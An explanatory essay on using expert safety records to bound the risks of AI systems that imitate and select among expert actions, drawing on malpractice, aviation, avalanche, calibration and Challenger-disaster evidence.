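Studies of surgeons' age are less clear. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 17 studies covering 7.3 million patients. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, while the three studies of medical care tended to favour younger doctors. An earlier meta-analysis, *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, found about 14% higher mortality among patients of old surgeons than among those of middle-aged ones. Definitions may explain some of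 the disagreement, because some studies in the 2026 review counted surgeons as older from age 45, which puts many people at the height of their careers in the older group. Heybati and colleagues also rated seven of the 17 studies as having a severe or critical risk of bias.

"A surgeon who performs this operation every week" is a safer description for a designer to use than "a surgeon with thirty years of experience", because the second also covers surgeons who now rarely operate.

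### How harm concentrates in a few practitioners

Averages for a profession can hide large differences among its members. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) analyzed 66,426 malpractice claims paid against 54,099 US physicians from 2005 through 2014. About 1% of all physicians accounted for 32% of the paid claims.

Some of that concentration would arise by chance. The study's figures imply roughly 870,000 physicians. If claims had fallen on them at random, about 0.3% would have had two or more, and these physicians would have accounted for 7% of all claims. The real concentration is several times greater, so physicians differ in their risk. Part of the difference comes from specialty, since neurosurgeons' risk of a further claim was four times that of psychiatrists. Past claims also predicted future ones. Physicians with three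 paid claims were about three times as likely as those with one to have another, and had a 24% chance of another within two years.

A designer could imagine a physician with no more than one paid claim in ten years. That would reduce the expected number of claims by only about a third, because physicians with a single claim accounted for the other 68% of claims.

The concentration is more worrying when the system selects strongly. Suppose that every physician contributes equally to the base distribution, and that the score rewards accepting operations that others decline. In the worst case, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take all its actions from the 1% of physicians with repeated claims, and its expected number of claims would be 32 times the profession's average. A profession with a tolerable average can therefore still be an unsafe base for a system that selects strongly.

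Malpractice claims are a crude measure of harm, however. *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* describes physicians' usual defense that a claim often reflects bad luck, and notes that lawyers may be readier to sue a doctor who has already paid a claim. In Boodman (2016), a news report on the work by Studdert and colleagues, a Florida State University academic suggested that some doctors accept riskier patients and attempt riskier treatments. Studdert agreed, but thought this couldn't explain the whole pattern and that substandard care was the obvious candidate. The study also found that more experienced physicians were more likely to face claims.

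Claims also depend heavily on the legal system. *Medical Malpractice in Neurosurgery* cites 2,131 closed claims against about 7,155 US neurosurgeons in ten years, and 95 against about 3,800 in Japan in 57 years. Those are rates of roughly 3% a year in the United States and 0.04% in Japan, while the study's own estimate for the Netherlands was 15.5%. Some of these counts are incomplete, and differences in surgeons' safety couldn't plausibly explain why the Dutch rate is hundreds of times the Japanese one. *High and low-risk specialties experience with the U.S. medical malpractice system* found that most US claims fail, because the patient drops them or a court dismisses them. Claims also miss mistakes that patients never learn about.

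### How work and careers distort the records

Experts often get the hardest cases, which can make them look worse than beginners even when they are better at everything. In the following invented example, the expert has a lower death rate for both easy and difficult operations:

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases | Share that are difficult | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1% | 6% | 80% | 5.0% |
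| Beginner | 2% | 10% | 10% | 2.8% |

Something like this may have happened in the hospital data in Lee's *Impact of Hospitalists Years of Experience on Clinical Outcomes of Inpatients*. Patients of hospitalists with four years' experience had much lower odds of returning to hospital within 30 days (odds ratio 0.38), but more of them died in hospital. The more experienced doctors also tended to treat patients with more urgent conditions.

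The bias can also run in the other direction, when less experienced professionals get the harder cases. In *Optimal surgeon and hospital volume thresholds to reduce mortality*, a study of heart bypass operations, 34% of low-volume surgeons' patients had kidney problems, against 27% of busier surgeons' patients. The low-volume surgeons' patients were also older and more likely to have had a heart attack, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit of practice. A designer therefore can't apply one standard correction and needs to compare people on similar work, as Tsugawa and colleagues did by using hospital shifts. Even then, accident counts can't separate skill from boldness, because some skilled people take on more risk.

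Turnover also distorts accident records, because unsafe people tend to leave. Suppose that half of a company's new workers have a 2% chance of a serious accident each year and the other half have a 10% chance. Nobody improves with practice, and anyone who has an accident leaves. The average risk starts at 6%. Ten years later, 82% of the safer workers remain but only 35% of the riskier ones, and the average has fallen to 4.4%. An observer might wrongly credit the fall to learning. Li and colleagues suspect a similar effect among the pilots they studied. The pilots' crash risk stayed fairly stable through their fifties, perhaps because medical examinations remove those whose health is failing.

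People leaving the profession matters less to a designer than to someone planning a training course, because the veteran a designer imagines is someone who stayed, and those who stayed are safer. But a profession can only remove people for faults that show. Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster will almost certainly retire with a clean record.

Colleagues and equipment prevent many errors and catch others before they do harm. *Hospital Volume and Operative Mortality in Pancreaticoduodenectomy and Hepatectomy*, a 2026 analysis of Japanese national data, compared hospitals rather than surgeons. For a major pancreas operation, the odds of death were 55% higher in hospitals with 19 or fewer cases a year than in those with 30 to 49, and 38% lower in those with 50 or more. In the 2003 Medicare study, the surgeon's own volume accounted for all of the apparent benefit of a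 busy hospital for aortic valve replacement, but only 24% for lung resection. Much of the rest probably comes from the people and facilities around the surgeon.

An AI system that imitates a surgeon does not automatically have the surgeon's team. If a surgeon makes a dangerous mistake in one operation out of 100, and colleagues catch nine out of ten of these mistakes, the record will show harm in one operation out of 1,000. From that record, a designer would expect a quantilizer with q = 0.1 to do harm in at most one operation out of 100, but the limit is one in ten if the system works without those colleagues.

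### What a clean record proves about disasters

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, defends a US rule that requires most new airline pilots to have 1,500 flight hours. Flying's *Flight Safety Foundation Calls for Sweeping Changes to Pilot Training* quotes an earlier union statement that the country had had no fatal passenger airline accidents since Congress passed the law behind the rule in 2010. In the two decades before, more than 1,100 people had died. ALPA (2026) credits the rule with saving lives and says the fatality rate fell by 99.8% up to 2024, but also mentions two accidents in 2025.

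The improvement is impressive, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from flight hours, because the same law also changed pilot training. The crash of a Colgan Air flight helped bring about the rule. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the first officer had fewer than 1,500 hours when Colgan hired her but 2,244 by the time of the accident, and investigators blamed the captain's response to a stall warning. The Air Current, a trade publication, argues that there is little evidence linking flight hours to accidents. Li and colleagues did find such a link, but they compared pilots above and below 5,000 hours, which doesn't test a threshold of 1,500.

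A simple formula gives the most that a clean record can establish. Suppose that every job has the same unknown chance p of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of n jobs without a disaster is (1 – p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would give such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 – p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 – p) = ln 0.05, which is about –3. When p is small, ln(1 – p) is very close to –p, so

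p ≈ 3/n.

Anyone who wants to support a claim that disasters happen at most once in a million jobs therefore needs 3 million clean jobs. Selection makes the requirement harder, because a quantilizer can multiply the limit by as much as 1/q:

| Clean jobs | Limit for the expert | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
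| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

With q = 0.01, the system will choose only from the top-scoring hundredth of what experts do. Just 30,000 of the 3 million clean jobs were of that kind, so the record supports a limit of only 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. If the true risk were at that limit, a system that acted 10,000 times would have a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster.

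These are upper limits, and the real risk may be far lower. A clean record can't show how much lower, and that gap matters most when the worst possible harm is large. Suppose a householder and the grid engineer each have 10,000 clean jobs behind them. The householder's worst outcome is a $300,000 house fire, so disasters missing from the record could add at most $90 to the expected cost of a job. The engineer's worst outcome costs $1 billion, so they could add up to $300,000 per job.

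In the earlier comparison, the engineer's guarantee was better than the householder's if the engineer's expected cost was below $800. Ordinary errors and violations accounted for $9 of that, so the chance of a billion-dollar disaster would have to be below about 0.8 in a million. Supporting that figure would take 3.8 million clean jobs. At 1,250 jobs a year, that is about 3,000 years of work by engineers with the same access to the grid.

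The formula also assumes that the jobs are independent, which they often aren't. If none of the 66 crashes that Li and colleagues counted was deliberate, the upper limit on the rate of deliberate crashes over 12.9 million hours would be about one per 4.3 million hours. But if willingness to crash a plane is a lasting trait of a few people, thousands of hours with the same pilot are repeated observations of one person. The sample is then 3,306 pilots, and the upper limit on the share of pilots with that trait is about one in 1,100.

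The choice of unit also matters for airlines. Fourteen years without a fatal accident would include many millions of flights, which is excellent evidence that any one flight is safe. It would be weaker evidence that any one year is safe, because the same record would be compatible with a fatal accident in about one year out of five. A widely used AI system is more like the whole airline industry than a single flight, because it acts so many times that a tiny risk per action can add up to a likely disaster.

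Larger records help only if conditions stay the same. Millions of jobs done with older equipment, or on routine requests, are weak evidence about an unusual request today. Warning signs occur more often than disasters, so a designer can learn more from them than from waiting for a disaster. Observers in airline cockpits, for example, already count rule-breaking on ordinary flights.

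## Checking for overconfidence and extra risk-taking

When accident records are too small to show how likely a disaster is, a designer could ask experts for estimates. A system that imitates an expert relies on such estimates anyway, because experts judge what could go wrong when they decide, for example, how thick to make a beam or when to abandon an operation. But experts may be too sure of their estimates, or may use their skill to attempt riskier things. There is fairly good evidence that people who know more make more accurate estimates but are often just as overconfident as people who know less. The evidence that skill leads to risk-taking is weaker, and most of it comes from skiing and driving.

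### Calibration and overprecision

People are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose an electrician estimates a range of times for each of ten jobs and is 90% sure of each range. The electrician is well calibrated if about nine jobs finish within their ranges, but overprecise, meaning too sure of the estimates, if only five do.

Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, distinguish overprecision from overestimation (thinking that you are better than you are) and overplacement (an exaggerated belief that you are better than others). An electrician who expects to work slowly and thinks colleagues are quicker can still be overprecise, giving ranges that are far too narrow.

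### Experts and novices on the same questions

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared experts and novices. They put 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. General differences between the groups, such as age, therefore could not easily explain the results. For each question, people gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the answer. The researchers told them to expect about four of the 40 answers to fall outside their ranges.

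| Share of 90% ranges that contained the answer | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about percentages | 44% | 41% |
| Questions about quantities | 43% | 36% |
| What other students predicted for the percentage questions | 75% | 48% |

On the percentage questions, the small difference between experts and novices could be due to chance. The experts' ranges were centered closer to the truth, which should have made them contain the correct answer more often, but they were also narrower, and the two effects nearly canceled out. On the quantity questions, the experts' ranges were better centered and no narrower, and experts did reliably better. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the quantity result is the exception. The answers to the IT quantity questions averaged more than 27 billion, and students may have struggled to make their ranges wide enough.

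The predictions came from 136 other students, who saw the percentage questions and guessed how each group had done. Their guesses were roughly right for novices but far too high for experts. They were just as high for fellow students answering questions about their own university, which suggests that experts overrate themselves in the same way.

An expert who misses as often as a novice usually misses by less. Suppose a householder's estimates of the load on a cable are typically off by 20% and an electrician's by 10%. The electrician is much safer if both leave the same safety margin, but loses that advantage by halving the margin because the estimate feels more certain. The experiment can't show which happens at work, because its experts knew more about a subject but weren't making judgments they made every day.

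### Professions with good feedback

Earlier studies that McKenzie and colleagues review found similar overprecision in several professions, with auditors as a partial exception:

| Group | Stated confidence | Ranges that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, petroleum and money-management professionals | 90% or 95% | Typically 40–60% |
| Exchange-rate forecasters, both professionals and amateurs | 90% | 40–56% |
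| Auditors estimating account balances | 98% | 93% |

The auditors' result may be partly due to the experimenters training them in probability and letting them revise their answers. The study also had no novices for comparison. The auditors were slightly underconfident when they gave 50% and 80% ranges, but the true value fell outside their 98% ranges 7% of the time instead of the expected 2%.

Even that small gap matters for tail risk. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 98% range extends 2.33 standard deviations on each side, while a range that contains the true value 93% of the time extends only 1.81. The true standard deviation is therefore 2.33/1.81 = 1.28 times as large as the auditor believes. If an equally overprecise engineer sets a safety margin that should fail once in a million times, the engineer will think it is 4.75 standard deviations wide. It is really only 4.75/1.28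 = 3.7, and will fail about once in 9,000 times. For someone whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 44% of the time, the same calculation gives one failure in 22. Engineers also rely on tests and building codes, so real margins should be much safer than this. But an expert's "one in a million" shouldn't be taken literally, because even slight overconfidence can make the true risk many times higher.

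Weather forecasters are the usual example of a well-calibrated profession. Prims and Moore cite research on forecasters and bridge players as evidence that plenty of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on 300 days, when the true chance is 20%, will see about 60 wet days instead of 30, so the mistake is obvious within a year.

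Experts get almost no such feedback about disasters. An electrician who puts the risk at one in a million per job, when it is ten times higher, still has a 69% chance of a clean record over a thirty-year career of 37,500 jobs. So the fact that experts are well calibrated about how long jobs take is little evidence that they are well calibrated about disasters.

Professional work can also reward precision over calibration. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a client can immediately see that an estimate is precise, but needs many estimates and their outcomes to judge whether the expert is well calibrated. Prims and Moore give the example of police officers, who grow more confident with experience that they can detect lies but may wait years for a verdict, which is a poor test of whether a suspect lied. Their five studies found that older people were more certain of their judgments, though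 this appeared mainly when people stated probabilities and not when they gave ranges. The correlation was only 0.16 in the first study, and age is not the same as expertise, but the result doesn't support the idea that experience alone improves calibration.

### Do range questions exaggerate overconfidence?

In a blog post, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that tests like these make people look more overconfident than they are. In conversation, a narrow answer is more useful than a wide one, so people give up some accuracy to be informative. For example, a dinner guest who says they'll arrive at "5:30ish" will sometimes be wrong, but "between 5 and 8" is less useful to the cook. The post cites estimates that people would have to make their ranges 5 to 17 times as wide to capture the true answer 90% of the time.

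Several findings fit this explanation. In one study, people's 99% ranges were about as wide as their 75% ranges. In another, people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated that only six were correct, so they didn't have 90% confidence in them. The form of the question also matters. When researchers asked directly for 80% ranges, the ranges contained the answer 39% of the time. When they asked for the lower and upper limits in separate questions, which removes the reward for a narrow range, the figure rose to 57%.

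One reader replied that people are still making a mistake if they fail to give a 90% range when they understand what one is and would gain from giving it. The response was that most studies offer no such gain, and that rewards for good calibration are hard to design. For example, someone could earn a perfect score by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one.

The objection is convincing about the size of the effect, so one failure in 22 is too pessimistic. But even with separate questions, people missed 43% of the time instead of 20%. The explanation also does little to reassure a designer whose system learns from what experts write, because the system would learn the informative guess and not the doubt behind it. Asking how likely a cable is to overheat should work better than asking for a range of temperatures.

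### Avalanche training and exposure to danger

Even a perfectly calibrated expert may choose to take more risks. According to the theory of risk homeostasis, people have a level of risk they are willing to accept, and when training or equipment makes them safer, they take more chances until they are back at that level. If this were completely true, an expert would achieve more than an ordinary person but be no safer.

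McCammon, in *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States*, looked for this effect in accidents from the winters of 1972–73 to 1999–2000. McCammon reviewed 546 incidents and found the victims' level of training in 344 of them. Each accident received a hazard score, which counted how many of seven warning signs were present, such as a high danger forecast, fresh wind-blown snow or recent avalanches nearby. A second score counted how many of six precautions the group had taken, such as carrying rescue beacons, agreeing on a plan or exposing as few people as possible at once. McCammon then divided the hazard score by one plus the number of precautions to get an index of relative risk:

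| Highest training in the group | Median hazard score | Median precautions | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Aware of avalanches, no course | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Basic course | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Advanced training and years of experience | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

Groups with more training took more precautions but did not face less hazard, and those with a basic course faced the most. If their hazard score had been the same as an untrained group's, their index would have been 2.1/3.2 = 0.66. It was 0.81, so the extra hazard canceled almost half of the benefit of their precautions. The most highly trained groups kept the whole benefit, which is evidence against the complete version of risk homeostasis. However, the index is only a rough guide, because it gives a shovel, which helps only after someone is buried, the same weight as a good plan.

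McCammon's *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* (2004) extended the work to 715 accidents, in 484 of which the level of training was known. Again, exposure to hazard did not fall significantly with training. Groups also faced more warning signs in terrain they knew. This was clearest among the most highly trained groups, who exposed themselves to about as much hazard on familiar slopes as people with little or no training. Groups with formal training took substantially more risk if they had met other people beforehand, while untrained groups took slightly less.

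If experts are less careful in familiar places, a designer might do better to imagine an electrician visiting a building for the first time. But that electrician would also lack local knowledge, and nobody has tested whether the avalanche result applies to electrical work.

### What accident-only studies miss

McCammon warned that these results might apply only to people who have accidents. This limitation could reverse the apparent conclusion. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 untrained and 1,000 trained groups go skiing. Half of the untrained groups choose dangerous slopes, but only a tenth of the trained ones do. One in 50 groups on a dangerous slope has an accident, and no other groups do. The records will then contain ten accidents among untrained groups and two among trained ones, all with the same hazard score. A researcher who saw only those 12 accidents would conclude that training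 made no difference to exposure, although it had reduced exposure by 80%.

The finding about familiar terrain has a similar weakness. Skiers who know a slope well may be able to cross it safely despite two or three warning signs. If so, accidents there will happen mainly on the worst days, and victims in familiar terrain will have higher hazard scores even if familiarity makes people safer overall.

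Johnson, Mannberg and colleagues (2020) also point out, in *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education*, that nobody knows how many trained and untrained people are in the mountains, or how often, so the accident counts can't be turned into rates. They add that the studies combine accidents up to thirty years apart, even though equipment and forecasts changed over that time, and that investigators who know a slope avalanched may find the danger more obvious than it was.

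Johnson and colleagues reach no conclusion about whether training works. They describe avalanche terrain as a "wicked learning environment" because skiers can make bad decisions for years without triggering an avalanche. An electrician judging the risk of disaster faces the same problem, which is a better-supported reason for concern than the hazard scores.

### The Castle Peak avalanche

A disaster involving professional guides shows how hard it is to identify overconfidence afterwards. On February 17, 2026, an avalanche near Castle Peak in California killed nine people from a party of 15, including three of its four guides. According to ABC News' *Backcountry guide company faces $150K in fines after state's deadliest avalanche* (2026), their employer, Blackbird Mountain Guides, said the guides had years of experience and certifications from the American Mountain Guides Association.

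SnowBrains' *Official Report on the Castle Peak, CA, Avalanche That Killed 9* quotes at length from the Sierra Avalanche Center's investigation of the accident. The group traveled through the runout zone of an avalanche path, where sliding snow comes to rest, at a time when avalanches were likely or very likely. It did not follow the accepted practice of exposing only one person at a time. But the investigators could not determine whether the group triggered the avalanche, and most of what led to the guides' decisions remained unknown. The investigators relied heavily on two survivors who had been near the back and had no part in planning the route.

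The guides may not have known that they were taking this risk. *New Report Sheds Light on Leadup to Castle Peak Avalanche* (Gegan, 2026) describes a preliminary report by the avalanche consultant Don Sharaf, which Blackbird released in August. Sharaf concluded that the guides most likely didn't recognize that they were in an avalanche path, because trees hid it and a blizzard made navigation very difficult. They had repeatedly tried to get farther from the runout zone but could not cross a creek. This would make the lack of spacing an error rather than a sign that skilled people had accepted more danger.

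Blackbird had an obvious interest in that explanation. California's workplace safety agency fined the company $151,300 for seven alleged violations, most of it for traveling in avalanche terrain when the danger was high. Blackbird appealed and has since closed, as Quarnstrom (2026) reported in November in *Backcountry Guide Company Behind Tahoe Avalanche Tragedy Closes Business*. The accident is good evidence that certified experts can omit a basic precaution in dangerous conditions, but it doesn't show that their expertise made them bolder.

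### Race drivers and skid training

Williams and O'Neill (1974) compared the ordinary road records of licensed race drivers in three US states with those of other drivers of the same age and sex. The study didn't select drivers because they had been in accidents. The race drivers had more crashes per person and more traffic violations, especially speeding. Some of the difference may come from mileage, since people who race cars probably also drive more.

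The study can't show that skill caused the crashes, because people who enjoy speed are more likely to take up racing. This uncertainty about cause matters less to a designer, as it does with veterans who stayed in a profession, because an imagined race driver has a race driver's habits whatever caused them.

Studies of skid training are better evidence about skill itself. Norway made a course in driving on slippery roads compulsory for new drivers, and Glad's evaluation in 1988 found that accidents on such roads increased among young men. A Swedish experiment by Gregersen (1996) suggests why. One group of learner drivers practiced braking and avoiding obstacles on a slippery track, while another had lessons designed to show them the limits of their ability. A week later, the first group rated their own skill more highly than the second group did, but performed no better.

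These were beginners who had taken a short course, like the skiers with basic avalanche training, and the same may not be true of professionals with years of practice. The results suggest that a designer should be most wary of a demonstrator who has just learned a technique and has seldom seen it fail.

### Selecting plans by the expert's own forecasts

Overconfidence can do more damage when a system selects among an expert's plans. Large projects may take years to produce results, so the system may have to score plans by the expert's forecasts. A plan can then score well because it is good or because the expert underestimated its risk, and the system is more likely to select it in either case. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

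Suppose an electrician is planning repairs to a factory where a fire would cost $100,000. The electrician always judges the risk of a cautious repair correctly. A fast repair saves more money but has a 2% risk of fire, which the electrician forecasts as 0.1% half the time and 3.9% the other half. The score is the saving minus the forecast cost of fires.

| Plan | Base probability | Saving | Forecast risk | True risk | Score | True value |
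|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious repair | 80% | $1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | $900 | $900 |
| Fast repair, risk underestimated | 10% | $2,000 | 0.1% | 2% | $1,900 | $0 |
| Fast repair, risk overestimated | 10% | $2,000 | 3.9% | 2% | –$1,900 | $0 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only the fast repairs whose risk the electrician underestimated. Their score is $1,900, but their true value is zero. Copying the electrician would be worth $720. The chance of a fire rises from 0.48% to 2%.

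The electrician's forecasts are correct on average, so a designer who checked only the average error would find nothing wrong. The hidden cost here is the part of the fire risk that the forecast misses. It averages zero across all plans but $1,900 across the selected ones. The 1/q guarantee doesn't limit this increase, because the hidden cost is negative when the forecast overestimates the risk. The designer can restore the guarantee by counting the full cost of fires, which is never negative. The guarantee then limits the chance of fire to 4.8%, ten times the electrician's own rate.

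An ordinary calibration test could also miss the problem. Of all the plans that the electrician gives a 0.1% chance of fire, about 0.3% lead to one, but of those that the system selects, 2% do. A designer should test forecasts among the top-scoring plans, using outcomes that happen often enough to measure, such as overheated cables. Where past records exist, the system can also use them in place of the expert's forecast. If it assigned every fast repair the 2% fire rate from the records, it would choose cautious repairs worth $900.

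An ordinary person's forecasts would usually be worse. Suppose that each score is the plan's true value plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions. On average, the share of a high score's lead over the average plan that reflects real quality is

V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the plans' true values and E is the variance of the errors. If V and E are equal for a householder, half of the lead is real. An expert whose errors are half as large has a quarter of the error variance, so 80% of the lead is real. But if the expert's plans also differ only half as much in quality, the share falls back to 50%, and the more accurate forecasts bring no improvement on this measure.

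The expert still has an advantage because the expert's plans need less selection. Scores in the top fifth, the expert's case, average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.4 for the top thousandth, the householder's case. If half of that margin is error in both cases, the system overrates the expert's selected plans by 0.7 standard deviations and the householder's by 1.7. A much higher target would remove the expert's advantage and might select the plans in which the expert was most overconfident.

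## Counting rule-breaking and the slow loss of safety margins

Besides misjudging risks through overconfidence, experts knowingly take risks by breaking rules they understand well. Such rule-breaking is much easier to study than disasters because it is so common. Airline crews do it on about half of ordinary flights. Most of these shortcuts do no harm, but many remove a safeguard. An AI system that selects actions for speed may take these shortcuts far more often than the experts do. It is unclear whether experts break rules more often than novices.

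### Errors and three kinds of violation

A pilot who forgets an item on a checklist has made an error, while a pilot who decides to do without the checklist has committed a violation. A National Academies guide to rule compliance in public transportation cites the psychologist James Reason, who argued that studying only mental slips and mistakes misses some of the more important ways in which people contribute to accidents. The guide also describes a survey of British rail shunters, the workers who move cars around a rail yard. From their answers, the researcher Rebecca Lawton distinguished three types of violation, shown here with invented examples:

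| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A worker regularly takes a shortcut | An electrician never tests that a circuit is dead before touching it |
| Situational | A worker breaks a rule to keep the job going in difficult conditions | An electrician works on a live panel because the customer can't lose power that day |
| Exceptional | A worker knowingly departs from a rule in unusual circumstances | An electrician breaks into a locked switch room to save someone from a shock |

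Lawton found that workers tended to see violations as well-meant attempts to get the job done. Employers may encourage this view. According to the guide, they often reward a worker who breaks a rule and finishes the job, but discipline one who breaks the same rule and has an accident. A score that measures only finished work rewards shortcuts in the same way.

### How NASA came to accept damage to its rocket seals

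A group can also lower its standards without anyone feeling that they have broken a rule. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas burned through the rocket's wall. For years, engineers had been finding damaged O-rings after shuttle flights.

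The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA had judged this damage. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes working from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and from transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Vaughan called the process normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a departure from its safety standards as acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. The same five steps recurred from launch to launch:

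1. Engineers found O-ring damage that they had not expected.
2. NASA officially acknowledged it as a possible danger.
3. Engineers analyzed the evidence.
4. Officials accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again and returned safely.

The damage NASA had just accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Suppose each review allows 10% more damage than the last. No single decision looks reckless, but after 24 reviews the limit is almost ten times the original.

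The warnings were also hard to interpret. Some were mixed, because after a repair several flights would return undamaged, which suggested that the repair had worked. Others seemed weak, because the damage had an unusual cause that engineers didn't expect to recur. Once damage became frequent, it seemed routine. Senior officials saw little of the detail, because day-long arguments among engineers were reduced to two pages and ten minutes by the final review.

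NASA took more reassurance from its safe shuttle flights than it should have. There were 24 before the Challenger accident, and by the 3/n rule, 24 safe flights exclude only a risk above about one in eight per launch. Allinson (1998) recounts in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, estimated one in 100 from past performance. At Feynman's rate, NASA had a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so those flights gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure.

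### Mistake or misconduct?

The Rogers Commission's official *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* blamed managers. It found that NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol first failed to recognize the faulty joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In July 1985 a NASA manager placed a "launch constraint" on later flights because of the O-rings, but the commission found that the manager regularly waived it. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reports that Thiokol engineers warned the night before the launch that cold could stiffen the rings and cause a disaster. Company executives and Marshall managers rejected their calls for a delay.

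Vaughan began with the same view but came to think the accident resulted from a mistake, not misconduct. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed exception made after such a review. The managers had therefore followed NASA's rules. The commission had also called only the seven working engineers who opposed the launch to testify, though fifteen took part in the final meeting.

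Allinson objects that this excuses people who had a choice. NASA had chosen a booster design that ranked last of four for engineering, and Vaughan herself writes that top officials purposefully weakened the safety system. Middle managers did not tell their superiors about the engineers' objections, and Allinson thinks it is no defense that the reporting rules didn't require them to. Senior managers later testified that they would have stopped the launch had they known. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who opposed the launch most strongly, complained to Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." His own explanation, which GlobalSpec quotes, was "intense customer intimidation".

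Vaughan's account is more convincing about the years before the accident, because the engineers who opposed the last launch had themselves written the assessments that accepted earlier damage. On the final night, however, the people who knew most about the seals objected and managers overruled them, which fits Allinson's account better.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 gives some support to Vaughan's account. NASA had grown used to foam breaking off during launch, and a piece of it fatally damaged the shuttle. Vaughan reports in *System Effects* that the investigation board found few differences between the organizational causes of this disaster and those of the Challenger disaster 17 years earlier. But Vaughan worked on the board's staff, so the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

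If Allinson is right, a designer choosing a demonstrator would benefit from imagining an engineer with the judgment and courage of those who objected. If Vaughan is right, honest and capable engineers would also have gradually accepted smaller safety margins, and a search of their work for broken rules would have found none.

### What observers see in airline cockpits

The best counts of ordinary rule-breaking come from Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA), in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on scheduled flights. Klinect, Murray and colleagues explain in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* how observers try to see crews' normal behavior. Most observers are pilots from the same airline. Crews can refuse to take part, observers record no names, and the airline agrees not to punish anyone for what the observers see. Afterwards, a panel checks the records against the airline's written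 procedures.

Werfelman (2013), in *Intentionally Noncompliant*, reports results from more than 20,000 of these observations at over 70 airlines. Observers recorded at least one intentional violation on 49% of flights. Flights with more violations also had more unintentional errors:

| Intentional violations on the flight | Average number of unintentional errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| One | 3.9 |
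| Two or more | 7.5 |

Common violations included leaving out altitude callouts and running a checklist from memory. Some were more serious, such as continuing to land when the rules required the crew to abandon the approach.

Observers can't always tell whether a violation is intentional. Some crews openly discuss breaking a procedure, often to save time. In other cases, observers infer intent from repetition. If a crew misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of flight, observers count one intentional violation. That rule could exaggerate the link in the table, because a forgetful crew is more likely to miss a callout repeatedly and so look deliberately noncompliant. Pilots also probably break fewer rules when someone is watching, so the true share of flights with a violation may be above 49%.

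Even if observers judged intent perfectly, the table wouldn't show that violations cause errors. A crew that skips a checklist loses a chance to catch its mistakes, but careless crews may also just break more rules and make more errors. Suppose that half of all crews are careful, averaging one error per flight and committing a violation on 20% of flights. The other half average five errors and commit a violation on 80% of flights. Flights with a violation would then average 4.2 errors and the others 1.8, even if violations had no effect on errors. Harder flights are a less likely explanation, because crews faced about as many threats, such as storms and malfunctions, whether or not they broke rules.

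Accident data don't settle the question either. Sumwalt's *Obtaining Better Compliance with Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs)* cites a review in which intentional noncompliance was a factor in 40% of airline accidents worldwide. That figure can't be compared directly with the 49% of ordinary flights that include a violation, because the accident review counted only violations that contributed to the crash. To find out how dangerous a particular violation is, a researcher would need to know how often it occurs on flights that end safely.

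### The Bedford crash

A crash in 2014 shows how a harmless-looking habit can remove an important safeguard. A Gulfstream business jet ran off a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), found that the pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the plane is parked. They would have discovered this if they had moved the controls through their full range before takeoff, as the checklist required. Flight data showed that they had not completed this check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs.

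The two pilots were experienced professionals, with about 11,250 and 18,530 flight hours. Their employer threatened to dismiss anyone who willfully ignored its procedures, and it had passed a safety audit in 2012. That audit relied on annual simulator tests to verify that pilots used checklists properly, and nobody observed the crew on a real flight. One of the pilots was the chief pilot, whose job included making sure pilots followed procedures.

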